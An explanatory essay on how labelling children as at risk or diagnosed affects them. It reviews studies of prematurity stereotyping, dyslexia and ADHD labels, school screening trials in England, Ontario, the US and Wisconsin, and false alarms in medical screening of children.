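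Stern and Karraker (1988), in *Prematurity Stereotyping by Mothers of Premature Infants*, showed 32 mothers of premature babies four videotapes of nine-month-olds, all born at full term. The mothers saw a baby as smaller, weaker, more passive and slower when the researchers described it as premature, so personal experience had not removed the stereotype. Stern and Hildebrandt (1986) had mothers play with an unfamiliar baby. Those who believed the baby was premature touched it less and gave it a toy meant for a younger child.

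In *An Examination of the Influence of Labeling on Ratings of Infant Behavior*, labelling babies premature changed men's and women's overall impressions of them but not their ratings on the detailed items of a standard test of newborn behaviour. They rated babies with the label as less healthy, less sociable, less intelligent and harder to care for, but the label did not change how confident they felt about looking after the baby. A letter that lists which letter sounds a child knows may therefore do less to change a parent's view than one that puts the child in a category, though none of these experiments tested school results.

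A mother's beliefs about her own child matter more than her views of unfamiliar babies on a screen. *Prematurity stereotyping and mothers' interactions with their premature and full-term infants* followed 56 mothers of premature babies and 59 mothers of full-term babies. At five, nine and 12 months, the mothers rated unfamiliar babies more negatively when researchers called them premature. Mothers who gave low ratings to babies with the same birth status as their own also behaved more negatively towards their own baby. Children had lower mental test scores at 32 months if their mothers saw them as vulnerable and had stereotyped more at five months.

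These last results are correlations, so a mother may see her baby as vulnerable because the baby really is developing slowly. The strength of a mother's stereotype also varied from one age to the next, so it does not look like a fixed attitude. Stern and Karraker (1992), in *Modifying the prematurity stereotype in mothers of premature and ill full-term infants*, found that information stressing how similarly premature and full-term babies develop largely removed the stereotype.

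The mothers in the videotape experiments had watched a stranger's baby for a few minutes. Parents have known their five-year-old for years, so a flag should shift their views less. But parents often have little idea how other five-year-olds read, and the school's letter may be their main source of information about that.

### What children notice

Kindergartners may never hear the word "flag", but they can see who leaves for the small group, which books that group reads and how adults talk to the children in it. Weinstein and colleagues (1987), in *Pygmalion and the Student*, found that 1st graders were as aware as 5th graders that teachers treat strong and weak pupils differently. The younger children were worse at guessing what the teacher expected of them personally, so a five-year-old may recognise the low group without concluding much from being in it.

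*What do young people think about their labels of literacy difficulty*, a review by Neesam, found that children aged five to 16 with dyslexia tend to have lower academic self-esteem, poorer emotional wellbeing and more difficulty with friendships. But the reading problem alone could cause this pattern. In a study Knight describes, children with symptoms of dyslexia, poor reading comprehension or difficulty with maths all had lower academic self-esteem than children without difficulties, and the three groups did not differ reliably from one another. Struggling at school therefore seems to be enough to lower self-esteem. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers need to compare labelled and unlabelled children who struggle equally.

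### Similar children with and without a label

Knight compared 14-year-olds who had a dyslexia label with similar children who did not. The children rated the statement "I am good at English" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The labelled children averaged 2.61, and the unlabelled children averaged 2.96. The labelled children also rated themselves about 0.2 points lower in maths, but not reliably lower in science. On average, they put their chance of going to university at 64%, compared with 68% or 69% for the unlabelled children.

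Knight takes the maths result as a sign that the label's effect extends to subjects that dyslexia does not directly affect. Another explanation is that some of these children also had trouble with maths or could not easily read the questions.

Kazda, McGeechan and colleagues (2022) made the most careful comparison for ADHD in *Association of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Diagnosis With Adolescent Quality of Life*. They used a survey that followed more than 8,000 Australian children from the age of six or seven. When a parent first reported an ADHD diagnosis, the researchers paired that child with an undiagnosed child of the same sex and age whose parents had described similar levels of hyperactivity and inattention, which gave them 393 pairs. At 14 or 15, all the children answered questions about their own lives.

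| Outcome at age 14–15 | With diagnosis | Without diagnosis | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of life (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.80 | No |
| Happiness (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.77 | Borderline |
| Belonging at school (12 to 60) | 44.3 | 46.9 | Yes |
| Academic self-image (1 to 4) | 2.70 | 2.84 | Yes |
| Belief in own ability to cope (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.85 | Yes |
| Had harmed themselves | 20% | 9% | Yes |

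The diagnosed teenagers were no better off on any measure, although the researchers had expected them to be. Most of the reliable differences were small, between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, but self-harm was more than twice as common among the diagnosed teenagers.

### How far matching can rule out other causes

Both studies used propensity score matching. The researchers estimated each child's chance of having the label from everything the survey recorded, such as test scores, sex and family income, and compared each labelled child with unlabelled children whose estimated chance was nearly the same. The matched groups should be similar on everything used in the estimate, but they may still differ in ways the survey did not record. The comparison is fair if one child received the label and a similar child did not because of luck, such as having an observant teacher. But if the labelled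 child's problems were worse in a way that nobody measured, the comparison makes the label look harmful even if it had no effect.

The second possibility is a serious one for Knight's study, which matched children on reading and maths scores at age seven but measured outcomes at 11 and 14. Children who kept struggling with reading after seven were more likely to be labelled than those who improved, so by 14 the labelled group had probably fallen behind its matches. The results fit this explanation, since matching removed most of the gap in teachers' expectations but only about a quarter of the gap in how children rated their own English. Knight wanted to match on later school results too, but too few labelled children had usable records.

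Kazda and colleagues repeated the matching at each age, which avoids much of this problem. But their information was about two years old when the diagnosis appeared, so the matching could miss a recent worsening in behaviour, which is a common reason for parents to take a child to a doctor. Three quarters of the diagnosed children were diagnosed before the age of 12. The researchers could not match these children on depression, anxiety or autism, because the survey did not ask all parents of younger children about these conditions.

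A hidden difference in depression rates could explain part of the gap in self-harm, but a difference large enough to explain all of it is hard to believe. As a rough calculation, suppose that the diagnosis had no effect on self-harm, and that 40% of teenagers with depression harmed themselves compared with 5% of the others. To produce the rates in the study, about 43% of the diagnosed teenagers would need to have had depression, compared with 12% of their matches. Hidden differences could more easily explain the other results. If the diagnosed children's problems were 0.4 standard deviations more severe than the survey recorded, and each standard deviation of severity lowered a child's academic self-image by half a standard deviation, that would explain the whole gap in self-image of about 0.2 standard deviations.

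Even perfect matching would not isolate the effect of the label, because many children diagnosed with ADHD also take medication or get other treatment. Kazda and colleagues measured the combined result of diagnosis and treatment. They call for a large randomised trial. Until researchers run one, the study is better evidence that diagnosis often fails to improve teenagers' lives than that it harms them.

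### What a correct label can give a child

In interviews, people with dyslexia describe diagnosis much more favourably. Knight summarises several studies in which they described feeling frustrated before the diagnosis and relieved after it. In one, participants said that their self-esteem had risen, apparently because they could now explain why reading was so hard. In another, the researchers argued for early diagnosis so that teachers would stop calling such pupils lazy or stupid. These accounts are first-hand, but the people who agree to such interviews may be those for whom the diagnosis went well.

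Gibby-Leversuch, Hartwell and Wright (2021), in *Dyslexia or Literacy Difficulties*, interviewed six British teenagers with dyslexia. Violet, aged 15, said that without the diagnosis "people would just assume that I was a bit dumb". Others worried that the word "dyslexia" could make people expect them to fail. Oz, aged 17, found it easier to tell people about his dyslexia after they knew he was clever than to convince them he was clever after they knew about it. All six were doing well at school, so the interviews leave out diagnosed teenagers who were doing badly.

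A label can have benefits besides relief. Children without a diagnosis are still likely to be given informal labels such as "lazy", which is worse than "dyslexic" because it blames the child and does not suggest any help. In the United States, a child whom a school identifies as having a specific learning disability has a legal right to an individual education plan, and Goodman and colleagues found that special education of this kind produced large gains. A named condition can also connect a child with other people who share it. All six teenagers had relatives with dyslexia or similar difficulties, and several of the young people whom Gibby-Leversuch and colleagues surveyed said that many dyslexic people are very clever. The West Virginia Department of Education's *Effects of Disability Labels on Students with Exceptionalities* (2012), a review of earlier research, also identifies dyslexia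 and high-functioning autism as conditions for which labels can lessen other harms.

Going without a diagnosis can also be harmful. *Risks Associated With Undiagnosed ADHD and/or Autism*, a systematic review, includes an Australian study of 31 undiagnosed people aged 15 to 25 who already had problems such as depression and anxiety when doctors referred them for an autism assessment. This does not prove that an earlier diagnosis would have prevented those problems, because people who are coping well rarely get referred. It is still a reason not to assume that the only effect of missing a child is that the child goes without a label.

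### A specific word or a vague one

The wording of a label may change its effect on self-esteem. Researchers gave a self-esteem questionnaire and a reading test to 75 children aged 8 to 15. Twenty-six had a dyslexia label, 26 had the general label "special educational needs", and 23 had no learning difficulties. After the researchers adjusted for how far each child's reading lagged behind their age, children with the general label had significantly lower self-esteem than either of the other groups.

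A label such as "dyslexia" gives a child a specific reason why reading is hard, whereas "special educational needs" could mean that something is wrong with everything. But the groups were small, and the children with the general label may have had wider difficulties that a reading test does not measure, which could have lowered their self-esteem whatever the label.

Gibby-Leversuch and colleagues invented two pupils with the same reading difficulties and progress. Charlie had been told that he had dyslexia, while Colin's teachers said that he had "literacy difficulties". Of the 36 young people whose answers the researchers analysed, a third had dyslexia, a third struggled with reading and writing but did not call it dyslexia, and a third had no such trouble.

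Many participants blamed Colin more. Some thought he might not be trying, or might be less intelligent, while Charlie could not help his genes. But they were also more hopeful about Colin. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated his chance of overcoming his difficulties at about 6 on average and Charlie's at about 3.6. The young people with dyslexia were the most pessimistic about Charlie, at 2.5. They may know from experience that the difficulty lasts, or they may have learned from the label not to expect much change.

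Labels for other conditions can also reduce blame while making a person seem more dependent. In *Beyond Case Vignettes*, Dings asked 88 German psychology students to judge short descriptions of behaviour, and half of them saw the name of a mental illness beside each description. The students who saw these names blamed the person less for the behaviour but thought the person needed more help from others.

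The usual wording of a flag, "at risk of reading difficulties", is closer to Colin's label than to Charlie's. It does little to protect a young child from blame, but it does not suggest that the problem is permanent. Schools could not prevent the blame by calling every flagged child dyslexic, because most of them are not.

### Children flagged by mistake

A wrongly flagged child has less to gain from a flag than a child who has a learning disability. Nobody had called her lazy, so the flag brings no relief, and it does not give her the legal rights that come with an identified disability. If she can already read simple words, the extra lessons teach her little.

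The flag can also mislead the adults around the child. Most five-year-olds write some letters backwards or lose their place in a book, and parents who have had a notice from the school may start to see these mistakes as symptoms. Dings found some evidence for this kind of error. The name of an illness changed how students judged even ordinary behaviours that are not part of any official diagnosis, such as constantly interrupting people. The students were judging strangers, and the labels were for conditions such as autism and depression, so the effect on a parent's view of a child's reading could be smaller.

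When a child is flagged by mistake, her own progress should often correct the error. Her parents will hear her read, and her teacher will probably move her out of the group. If low self-esteem comes mostly from struggling, reading well also gives her some protection from it. The harm is likely to last longer for a child near the cut-off, who reads poorly enough to keep adults worried but not poorly enough to need the support. Kazda and colleagues found that the differences between diagnosed and undiagnosed teenagers tended to be largest among those diagnosed at six or seven, and smaller among those with the most severe symptoms. Younger children and milder cases are also the ones a school screen is most likely to flag by mistake. But the groups were too small to establish either pattern, and the diagnosed children all had a diagnosis reported by their parents, which is a much stronger label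 than a flag.

Few studies follow wrongly flagged children. Knight, and separately Kazda and colleagues, studied children with a named condition but could not identify which of them did not really have it. Following wrongly flagged children would require reassessing every flagged child to find them, then staying in contact for years with them and with similar children whom the tool had never flagged.

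## What happened to children when flagging was put to the test

Researchers who compare labelled children with unlabelled ones can rarely be sure that the two groups were alike to begin with. Four studies largely avoid this problem because chance, or a point or two on a scale, decided whether a child was flagged or whether the school acted on the flag. Two are randomised trials, from England and Canada, and two are American studies that compare children on either side of a cut-off. Only one of the four concerns reading. The others tested flags for ADHD symptoms, slow general development and the risk of not finishing high school on time.

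### A list of names in English schools

Teachers in 2,040 English primary schools rated 73,367 pupils aged four and five for signs of ADHD near the end of the pupils' first year at school. For each child, the teacher answered yes or no to 18 questions, one for each symptom in the American psychiatric manual (Sayal, Merrell and colleagues, *Academic Outcomes following a school-based RCT for ADHD*). Children with six or more symptoms of inattention, or six or more of hyperactivity and impulsiveness, counted as "high scorers". This cut-off flagged 11% of the children.

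The researchers then randomly divided the schools into four groups. One group received a list of its high scorers' names after the children had moved up a class. Another received a booklet about ADHD-like behaviour and ways to help such children in class. A third received both, and the control schools received neither. Teachers in every group had rated their pupils, so the names-only schools differed from the control schools only in getting the results back. Because the names-only schools received no advice, money or extra teaching with the list, this is the cleanest test of a flag on its own among the four studies.

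Most of the flags were probably false positives. When the children were ten, the parents of 378 high scorers filled in a questionnaire, and 103 said their child had seen a specialist such as a paediatrician or child psychiatrist. In *Predictors of and Barriers to service use for children at risk*, Sayal, Mills and colleagues interviewed the parents of 81 children who had seen a specialist and 81 who had not. Thirty-six of the children who had seen a specialist met the criteria for ADHD, as did four of the others. If the same rates held for all 378, about 60 had ADHD, or roughly one in six. This is a crude estimate, because most of the parents approached did not reply, and some children who had ADHD at five may have grown out of it by ten.

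Sayal, Owen and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of Early School-Based Screening and Intervention Programs for ADHD*, had data from the same questionnaires on 487 children, most of them high scorers, from 308 of the schools. None of the three interventions improved the children's behaviour, their learning in class or their access to specialist care. Children in the names-only schools had about twice the odds of a high score for hyperactivity and inattention on their parents' ratings as those in the control schools (odds ratio 2.11, 95% confidence interval 1.12 to 4.00). Doubling the odds does not quite double the risk. If 30% of children in the control schools had a high score, for example, about 47% would have one in the names-only schools.

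The reassuring result comes from a much larger group. Sayal, Merrell and colleagues obtained the scores of 52,075 of the children, 71% of the original number, in the national English and maths tests taken at ten or eleven. Among children with high symptom scores, neither the names nor the booklet had made any difference. Among all pupils, with or without symptoms, the booklet had raised maths scores by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, though the researchers accept that this gain could be due to chance.

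Both results could be right, since a child's behaviour at home can get worse while test scores stay the same. But the evidence for harm is weaker, partly because the study had three interventions and three main outcomes, which allows nine comparisons with the control schools. If no intervention had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be roughly a one in six chance that at least one would look as strong as this.

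The apparent harm also showed up in different schools at different times. Two years after the trial began, there were signs of lower reading and maths scores in the schools that had received both the names and the booklet, but not in those that had received only the names. By the time the children were ten, the apparent harm was to behaviour, and it was in the names-only schools. If the booklet showed teachers how to use the list well, that would explain the later result but not the earlier one, while chance would explain both.

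It is also unclear how a list of names could have affected the parents' ratings. Parents did not know which group their school was in, and the researchers did not tell them which children were on the list, though Sayal and colleagues acknowledge that teachers may have told some of them. A mother who learned that her five-year-old had many ADHD symptoms might describe the same fidgeting as more severe five years later. The flag would then have changed her view rather than the child's behaviour. If teachers did not tell parents, the list could have affected the ratings only through how teachers treated the children.

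Only 60% of the schools the researchers approached for the follow-up took part, and only 41% of parents in those schools replied, with fewer replies from deprived areas. The low response probably did not create the difference, because parents in all four groups were about equally likely to reply, but it means the result may not hold for poorer families.

The test scores are stronger evidence, but they cannot exclude a small harm. If 11% of the 52,075 children were high scorers, there were about 5,700 of them, roughly half in schools that received names. By a rough calculation, a comparison of this size would probably have revealed a difference of 0.08 standard deviations but could easily have missed one of 0.04. Research on teachers' expectations suggests that a label lowers achievement by about 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations. The trial is therefore good evidence that giving schools a list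 of names neither raises children's test scores nor greatly lowers them, and weak evidence that it makes their behaviour worse.

Teachers may also have learned little from the list, which was based on a colleague's opinion of children they would soon be watching every day. When new teachers rated a sample of the children 18 months after the first ratings, the two sets correlated at 0.64, so teachers often saw the same problems without any list. A score from unfamiliar software might have more influence.

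The flag combined symptoms of inattention and impulsiveness. Across the whole sample, children with more inattention at five had lower test scores at ten or eleven, while children with more impulsiveness had slightly higher scores. The researchers suggest that a child who blurts out answers may be interested in the lesson. A teacher could therefore expect poor results from a child who was flagged only for impulsiveness but is likely to do well.

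### Preschool screening in Ontario

The English schools received no help in acting on the flags. *Evaluation of public health preschool child developmental screening* (1987) describes an earlier trial in which some flagged children got follow-up. It covered all 4,797 four- and five-year-olds registering for kindergarten in three southern Ontario school districts. The researchers used the Denver Developmental Screening Test, a short check of a young child's language, movement and social skills. They randomly assigned children to take the test and get follow-up if flagged, to take the test without follow-up, or not to take it.

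As follow-up, a flagged child went to the family doctor for an assessment, and the child's teacher met the school nurse to discuss the result. Parents received counselling, and the nurse monitored the child at school.

At the end of the third school year, flagged children who had received this follow-up did no better on tests of achievement, thinking and development than flagged children who had not. Parents in the two groups also reported no difference in their children's mental, social or behavioural wellbeing. The only difference was that parents in the follow-up programme worried more about how their child was doing at school, which the researchers saw as a possible harm from labelling.

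Some of the worry was justified, because flagged children had substantially more problems at school than children who had passed the test or had never taken it. *Predicting problems in school performance from preschool health, developmental and behavioural assessments*, by Cadman, Walter and colleagues, followed 1,999 children who started school in Ontario's Niagara region in 1980. Cairney and colleagues report that the Denver test, combined with the parents' account of the child's health and behaviour, had a sensitivity of 44% and a specificity of 85% for problems at school by the age of eight. About 40% of flagged children had such problems, compared with 13% of the children whom the screen had cleared, so the parents of the other 60% of flagged children had little reason to worry.

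Adding a rating from the kindergarten teacher raised the share of correct flags from 40% to 53% and sensitivity from 44% to 59%. However, this required waiting until the child had spent time in a classroom.

The trial provides little evidence about whether early teaching works, because the programme did not include any. It included a doctor's appointment and a meeting between a teacher and a nurse, which might uncover a hearing problem but would not teach a child to read. The main comparison also involved only the flagged children, a fraction of the 4,797, so the researchers could have missed a small benefit. Still, many schools today do much the same as the Ontario programme did, informing parents, discussing the child and monitoring progress. The trial suggests that these steps alone make parents more anxious without helping the child.

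### American 1st graders just below the cut-off

The third study did involve extra teaching. *Evaluation of Response to Intervention Practices for Elementary School Reading* (Balu, Zhu and colleagues, 2015), the US Department of Education's evaluation of tiered support, covered 146 elementary schools in 13 states during the 2011–12 school year. All had used tiered reading support for at least three years. Each school screened its pupils in autumn and had its own cut-off score, below which a child would normally receive Tier 2 or Tier 3 lessons.

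Comparing all the flagged children with all the others would be pointless, since the flagged children were weaker readers from the start. The researchers used regression discontinuity instead, as Umansky did for English learners. A child one point below the cut-off usually joins a reading group and a nearly identical child exactly on it does not, so a gap between the two in spring is probably due to what the school did:

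effect of the flag = expected spring score just below the cut-off − expected spring score just above it

Few children score exactly at the cut-off, so the researchers also use those who score a little further away. They fit one line to the results of children below the cut-off and another to the results of children above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. The method works only if nothing else changes at that score and teachers cannot push particular children across it. It measures the effect only on children close to the cut-off.

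| Grade | Test in spring | Effect of assignment to extra lessons (standard deviations) | Could chance easily explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Broad reading test | −0.17 | No |
| 1st | Reading common words quickly | −0.11 | Borderline |
| 2nd | Reading common words quickly | +0.10 | Yes |
| 3rd | State reading test | −0.01 | Yes |

The loss of 0.17 standard deviations for 1st graders equals about a tenth of a year's learning. It is an average, and estimates for the 119 schools with usable 1st-grade data ranged from −1.18 to +0.53. The effect was negative in 81 schools, though reliably so in only 15, and positive in 38, reliably so in four. The researchers found no feature, such as the number of screening tests used or the share of poor pupils, that consistently separated schools with better results from those with worse ones.

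These results do not show that extra reading lessons harm weak readers. The schools placed 41% of 1st graders in Tier 2 or Tier 3 in autumn, so a child close to the cut-off was often not far below the middle of the class. Such children are the most likely to be false positives. The method cannot assess the weakest readers, who may have benefited much more from the lessons. Balu and colleagues say it would be misleading to conclude that intensive help is wrong for children far below the cut-off.

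For children right at the cut-off, regression discontinuity measures the net effect of flagging, which combines the benefit of correct flags with the harm of wrong ones. In 1st grade this effect was negative, so on average these schools' cut-offs flagged too many children, at least for the kind of lessons they offered. A stricter cut-off would have spared the children near the line and left more time for the weakest readers.

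### Label or lessons?

The label and the lessons both changed at the same score, so the evaluation measures their combined effect and cannot show which one caused the loss. A child just below the cutoff joined a different group, followed a different timetable and had a teacher who knew the result.

There is good reason to suspect that the lessons were at fault. About two thirds of the schools gave at least some of the extra help during the main reading lesson, so it may have replaced ordinary teaching instead of adding to it. Nearly half of the schools also ran intervention groups for some children who read at or above grade level. In those schools, groups below grade level got 155 minutes of intervention a week and groups at or above it got 160, so flagged children got no more intervention, and their teaching may have been simpler. About nine in ten of the small groups below grade level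 worked on phonics during the main reading lesson, compared with about half of the groups at or above it. A child who could already sound out words would have gained little from phonics.

Balu and colleagues list three plausible causes that they did not test. Schools may have identified the wrong children, the extra lessons may not have suited children near the cut-off, and those lessons may have fitted poorly with the ordinary ones. Balu and colleagues do not mention lower teacher expectations, which could also have contributed because teachers get the autumn test results when they have only just met the class. But the loss was at least twice what research on expectations would predict, so this label effect could probably explain only part of it.

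By winter, about half of the 1st graders who had started in Tier 2 had moved, either back to ordinary lessons or up to Tier 3. These moves must have corrected some of the wrong flags, but a few months in the wrong group may already have set some children back.

Smaller studies have had better results. Balu and colleagues counted 27 studies since 1999 on extra help for struggling readers, and these supported the view that well-designed, closely monitored small groups can improve specific reading skills, especially in 1st grade. *Evaluating the Effects of Supplemental Reading Intervention* (2018) is a close comparison because it also used regression discontinuity, with 318 pupils in 1st to 3rd grade at four schools in different districts. Children who received Tier 2 lessons became better at hearing the sounds in words and at decoding, but not at reading fluently or understanding what they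 read.

The most likely reason for the difference is the quality and amount of teaching. The four schools belonged to a state programme to improve tiered support, and the researchers conclude that extra lessons help when they make teaching significantly more intensive. In most earlier studies, which often had fewer than 100 pupils, researchers designed the lessons and checked that teachers followed them. The 146 schools in the federal evaluation ran their own programmes without outside supervision, as most schools do. A flag that leads to well-run lessons can help a child, but ordinary schools may not match the results of supervised studies.

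### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The fourth study tested flags from software, though the pupils were older and the flags were for dropout risk. In 2012 Wisconsin began using its Dropout Early Warning System to predict which middle-school pupils would finish high school on time. The pupils took no special test. Machine-learning models used more than 40 facts about each pupil and school, including test scores, absences, suspensions, family income and race. Twice a year, schools received a list of pupils, each marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high.

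*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 8th graders with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the pupils labelled low-risk did, as did 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labelled high-risk. The system therefore sorted pupils well, but most of the pupils it labelled high-risk still graduated on time. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) puts the share of wrong predictions at nearly three quarters. That figure can only refer to the high-risk predictions, since the low-risk ones were almost always right.

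The Markup reports that the system was wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white pupils, whereas Perdomo and colleagues found its scores more accurate for non-white pupils. The two probably reached different results because they measured different things. In 2019–20, 75% of Black pupils in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with 94% of white pupils. A gap like this can produce more false alarms in one group even if a given score means the same thing in both, as with the two groups in the imaginary school district.

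Wisconsin's system underestimated all pupils' chances of graduating, but white pupils' most of all. White pupils with a score of about 35% and non-white pupils with a score of about 60% both graduated around 80% of the time. A school that worked up the list from the lowest score would have offered help to the white pupils first, although their real risk was no higher. Non-white pupils could therefore have had more false alarms as a group and still have been offered help later than white pupils with the same risk.

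Perdomo and colleagues tested whether a red label changed anything by comparing pupils within one percentage point of the state's cutoff for it. The state labelled pupils red, or high risk, if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of error of about three percentage points, was below 78.5%. The comparison included only districts whose staff had logged on to the system at least once a year.

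| Change of label | Effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval | Pupils compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

The best single guess is that a red label helped a little, but the data also fit no effect or a slight harm. The estimated gain of 4.8 points is probably too high. It is about the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles, and a colour on a staff dashboard is unlikely to help a pupil as much as a move to a much better school. The lower end of the interval makes a large harm unlikely, so if red labels led teachers to give up on pupils near the cutoff, the extra help those pupils received must have made up for most of the damage.

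Other trials of dropout warnings also found little benefit. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Schools in the larger trial found the systems hard to put into practice.

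Pupils may not have known about their labels, which limits what the study can show about stigma. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black pupils at a high school near Milwaukee, wrote in The Markup that they first heard of the system from a reporter, in the second half of their junior year. Newton objected that the words "high risk" do not motivate anyone to graduate. Any harm before then would have come mostly through staff who saw the list. García Mathewson's *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* quotes lawyers who argue that a state needs a strong reason to treat pupils differently by race, and that preventing dropouts is a good reason only if the labels actually prevent them.

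Perdomo and colleagues also questioned whether the state needed to label individual pupils. They built a second model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income. Of the 11% of pupils it rated most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% of the 11% chosen by a model that also used facts about each pupil. If extra help raises any such pupil's chance of graduating by about the same amount, giving it to whole schools would do as much good overall without singling anyone out, but struggling pupils in successful schools would get lower priority. The approach works in Wisconsin because rich and poor pupils mostly attend different schools, and the researchers caution against using it where they don't.

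Wisconsin withdrew its dropout early warning scores from its dashboards on 12 October 2023 while it considered their future, according to the Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. It told districts to rely on local data instead.

### Why flags often change nothing in the classroom

One reason for these weak results is that many schools do not act on flags. *(Not so) universal literacy screening* (Ozernov-Palchik, Elizee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the MIT survey of 251 educators in 39 states who took part in screening children in kindergarten to 3rd grade. The researchers asked what percentage of the children who qualified for help through screening got proper help. In response, 28% said between 10% and 30%, 21% said between 30% and 60%, 35% said more than 60%, and the rest were unsure. Taking the middle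 of each range gives an average estimate of about half.

If half of the flagged children get help, the hypothetical screen of 1,000 children looks much less useful. Of the 90 children it flags correctly, 45 would get no help, and 90 of the 180 it flags wrongly would get no extra teaching to make up for the mistake.

The educators' answers suggest why this happens. About three quarters felt confident interpreting the results, but only 38% felt confident using them to plan tiered teaching. They complained much more often about delayed decisions and patchy tiered support than about a shortage of teaching materials. One respondent had learned how to set up the test and find the data, but not "what exactly the data shows".

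Screening can also use up the time that flagged children need. Eighty-one per cent of respondents said their schools tested three times a year, and a third said a test took more than half an hour. Some said classroom teachers were frustrated that reading specialists had stopped giving lessons to administer tests.

Some teachers also doubt the results, often with good reason. Four in five had experienced interruptions during testing, and about half at least sometimes tested a child again because they did not trust the score. Forty per cent marked an answer wrong when it reflected the first language of a child learning English, although all three specialists the researchers consulted would have marked it right. Teachers who ignore flags from such tests may protect some children from mistakes, but they will also miss some children who need help.

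The true share of flagged children who get help could be well above or below half. Recruiting through social media may have biased the sample, and nearly 30% of the answers were missing, mostly because respondents gave up partway through. Only a quarter of respondents were classroom teachers, and nobody checked the estimates against school records.

### The four studies together

The studies differ in what followed a flag, and this seems to matter more than the flag itself.

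| Study | What followed a flag | Effect on the child | Sign of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| English ADHD trial | The school received the child's name | None on English or maths | Twice the odds of high parent-rated symptoms, in a small subsample |
| Ontario trial | Doctor's assessment, counselling and monitoring | None after three school years | More parental worry |
| US tiered reading | Small-group reading lessons | Worse reading in 1st grade, no reliable effect in 2nd or 3rd | The loss in 1st grade |
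| Wisconsin warnings | Priority for whatever help the school had | On-time graduation up 5 points or unchanged | None measured |

In England and Ontario, flagging provided information but no extra teaching, and the children's test results did not improve. This counts against the argument, sometimes made by supporters of screening, that identifying a child is valuable in itself because teachers and parents will then find a way to help. Both trials gave them several years to do so. The evidence from Ontario is stronger, since parents there knew enough to worry and had a nurse and a doctor to advise them.

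The studies also do not support the fear that a flag alone ruins a child's prospects. In England, schools received the names of several thousand flagged children but no extra help for them, and any harm to the children's test scores was too small to detect. The strongest statistical evidence of a loss comes from the US reading study, where the flag also changed the children's lessons. For a wrongly flagged child, an unsuitable reading group may therefore be a bigger risk than a teacher's lower opinion.

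Both conclusions rest on averages across correctly and wrongly flagged children. None of the four studies reports results for the two groups separately, so a benefit to the children who had a problem could have cancelled out a harm to those who did not. The four studies also mostly measured test scores and graduation, so they could have missed effects on self-image and self-harm, where the studies of teenagers with a diagnosis found their clearest differences.

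The results are still evidence against flagging children who will get no help, because nothing then offsets the kind of worry the Ontario parents reported. When children do get help, the outcome depends on its quality, and those near the cut-off have the least to gain.

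## What medical screening shows about false alarms

Doctors usually find out within days or weeks which alarms were false, because they can check a positive screening result with a more accurate test. Medical researchers can therefore follow wrongly flagged people separately, and they have measured how long the worry lasts and whether parents keep treating a healthy child as ill. None of the four school studies followed wrongly flagged children separately.

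### Heart murmurs

The oldest evidence about children concerns heart murmurs, which are extra sounds heard through a stethoscope as blood flows through the heart. Up to 80% of children have a murmur at some point in their early years, according to *Heart Murmurs in Children* (2022), and most murmurs in older children are innocent, meaning the heart is healthy. A murmur is therefore a much less reliable sign of trouble than a school flag.

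In *The Morbidity of Cardiac Nondisease in Schoolchildren*, Bergman and Stamm (1967) examined Seattle pupils whose families or schools believed they had heart disease. About four in five had healthy hearts, yet adults had restricted the activities of about 40% of these healthy children. So for every 100 pupils with the label, about 32 were healthy but restricted, while only about 20 had heart disease. Bergman and Stamm concluded that the mistaken belief that children had heart disease caused more disability than heart disease itself.

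In interviews published in 1993, by contrast, none of the parents of 71 schoolchildren said that they restricted their child's activities, one to five years after a children's heart specialist had examined the child. With so few families, the true share could still be about 4%, but it is very unlikely to be 40%. Twelve parents (17%) were still concerned about the murmur, and concern was more common among those who had been less than "very satisfied" with the visit to the specialist. *Innocent murmurs* (2006) also found no restrictions among 40 parents who answered a questionnaire.

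Attitudes may have changed between the studies, and some parents may not admit to a researcher that they keep a healthy child off the football pitch. The studies also chose their families differently. Bergman and Stamm looked for children who still carried the label, so they found families whom nobody had reassured. The later families had all been to a specialist. If the way families were chosen explains most of the difference, a clear answer from a specialist ends the restrictions but leaves some parents worried.

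In a study from Turkey, *Parental anxiety levels before and after pediatric cardiology evaluation with echocardiography*, Kıztanır and Elmalı (2026) questioned 241 parents of children under two with a heart murmur. After a wait of one to two weeks, a specialist examined each child, scanned the heart with ultrasound and explained the result. The parents' average anxiety score, on a scale from 20 to 80 where 40 or more indicates significant anxiety, fell from 51.2 just before the appointment to 45.9 about half an hour later. Parents who had just learned that their child's heart was completely normal still averaged 48.

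The parents had only minutes to take in the news, so their anxiety may have kept falling afterwards. The 31 parents whose child had a small defect that needed monitoring were at least as relieved as the others, which suggests that the end of the uncertainty mattered as well as the news itself.

### Newborn blood tests

Newborn screening provides more evidence, because many countries test nearly every baby. A few days after birth, blood from the baby's heel is tested for rare, serious conditions such as congenital hypothyroidism, a lack of thyroid hormone that can cause permanent intellectual disability. The largest screening centre in Guangxi, China, tests about 200,000 babies a year. Tu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a false-positive result in newborn congenital hypothyroidism screening on parents*, put the false positive rate there at about 1% and the prevalence at one in 1,694.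 These rates imply about 2,000 false alarms a year and at most 118 detected cases, so only about 6% of positive results are correct.

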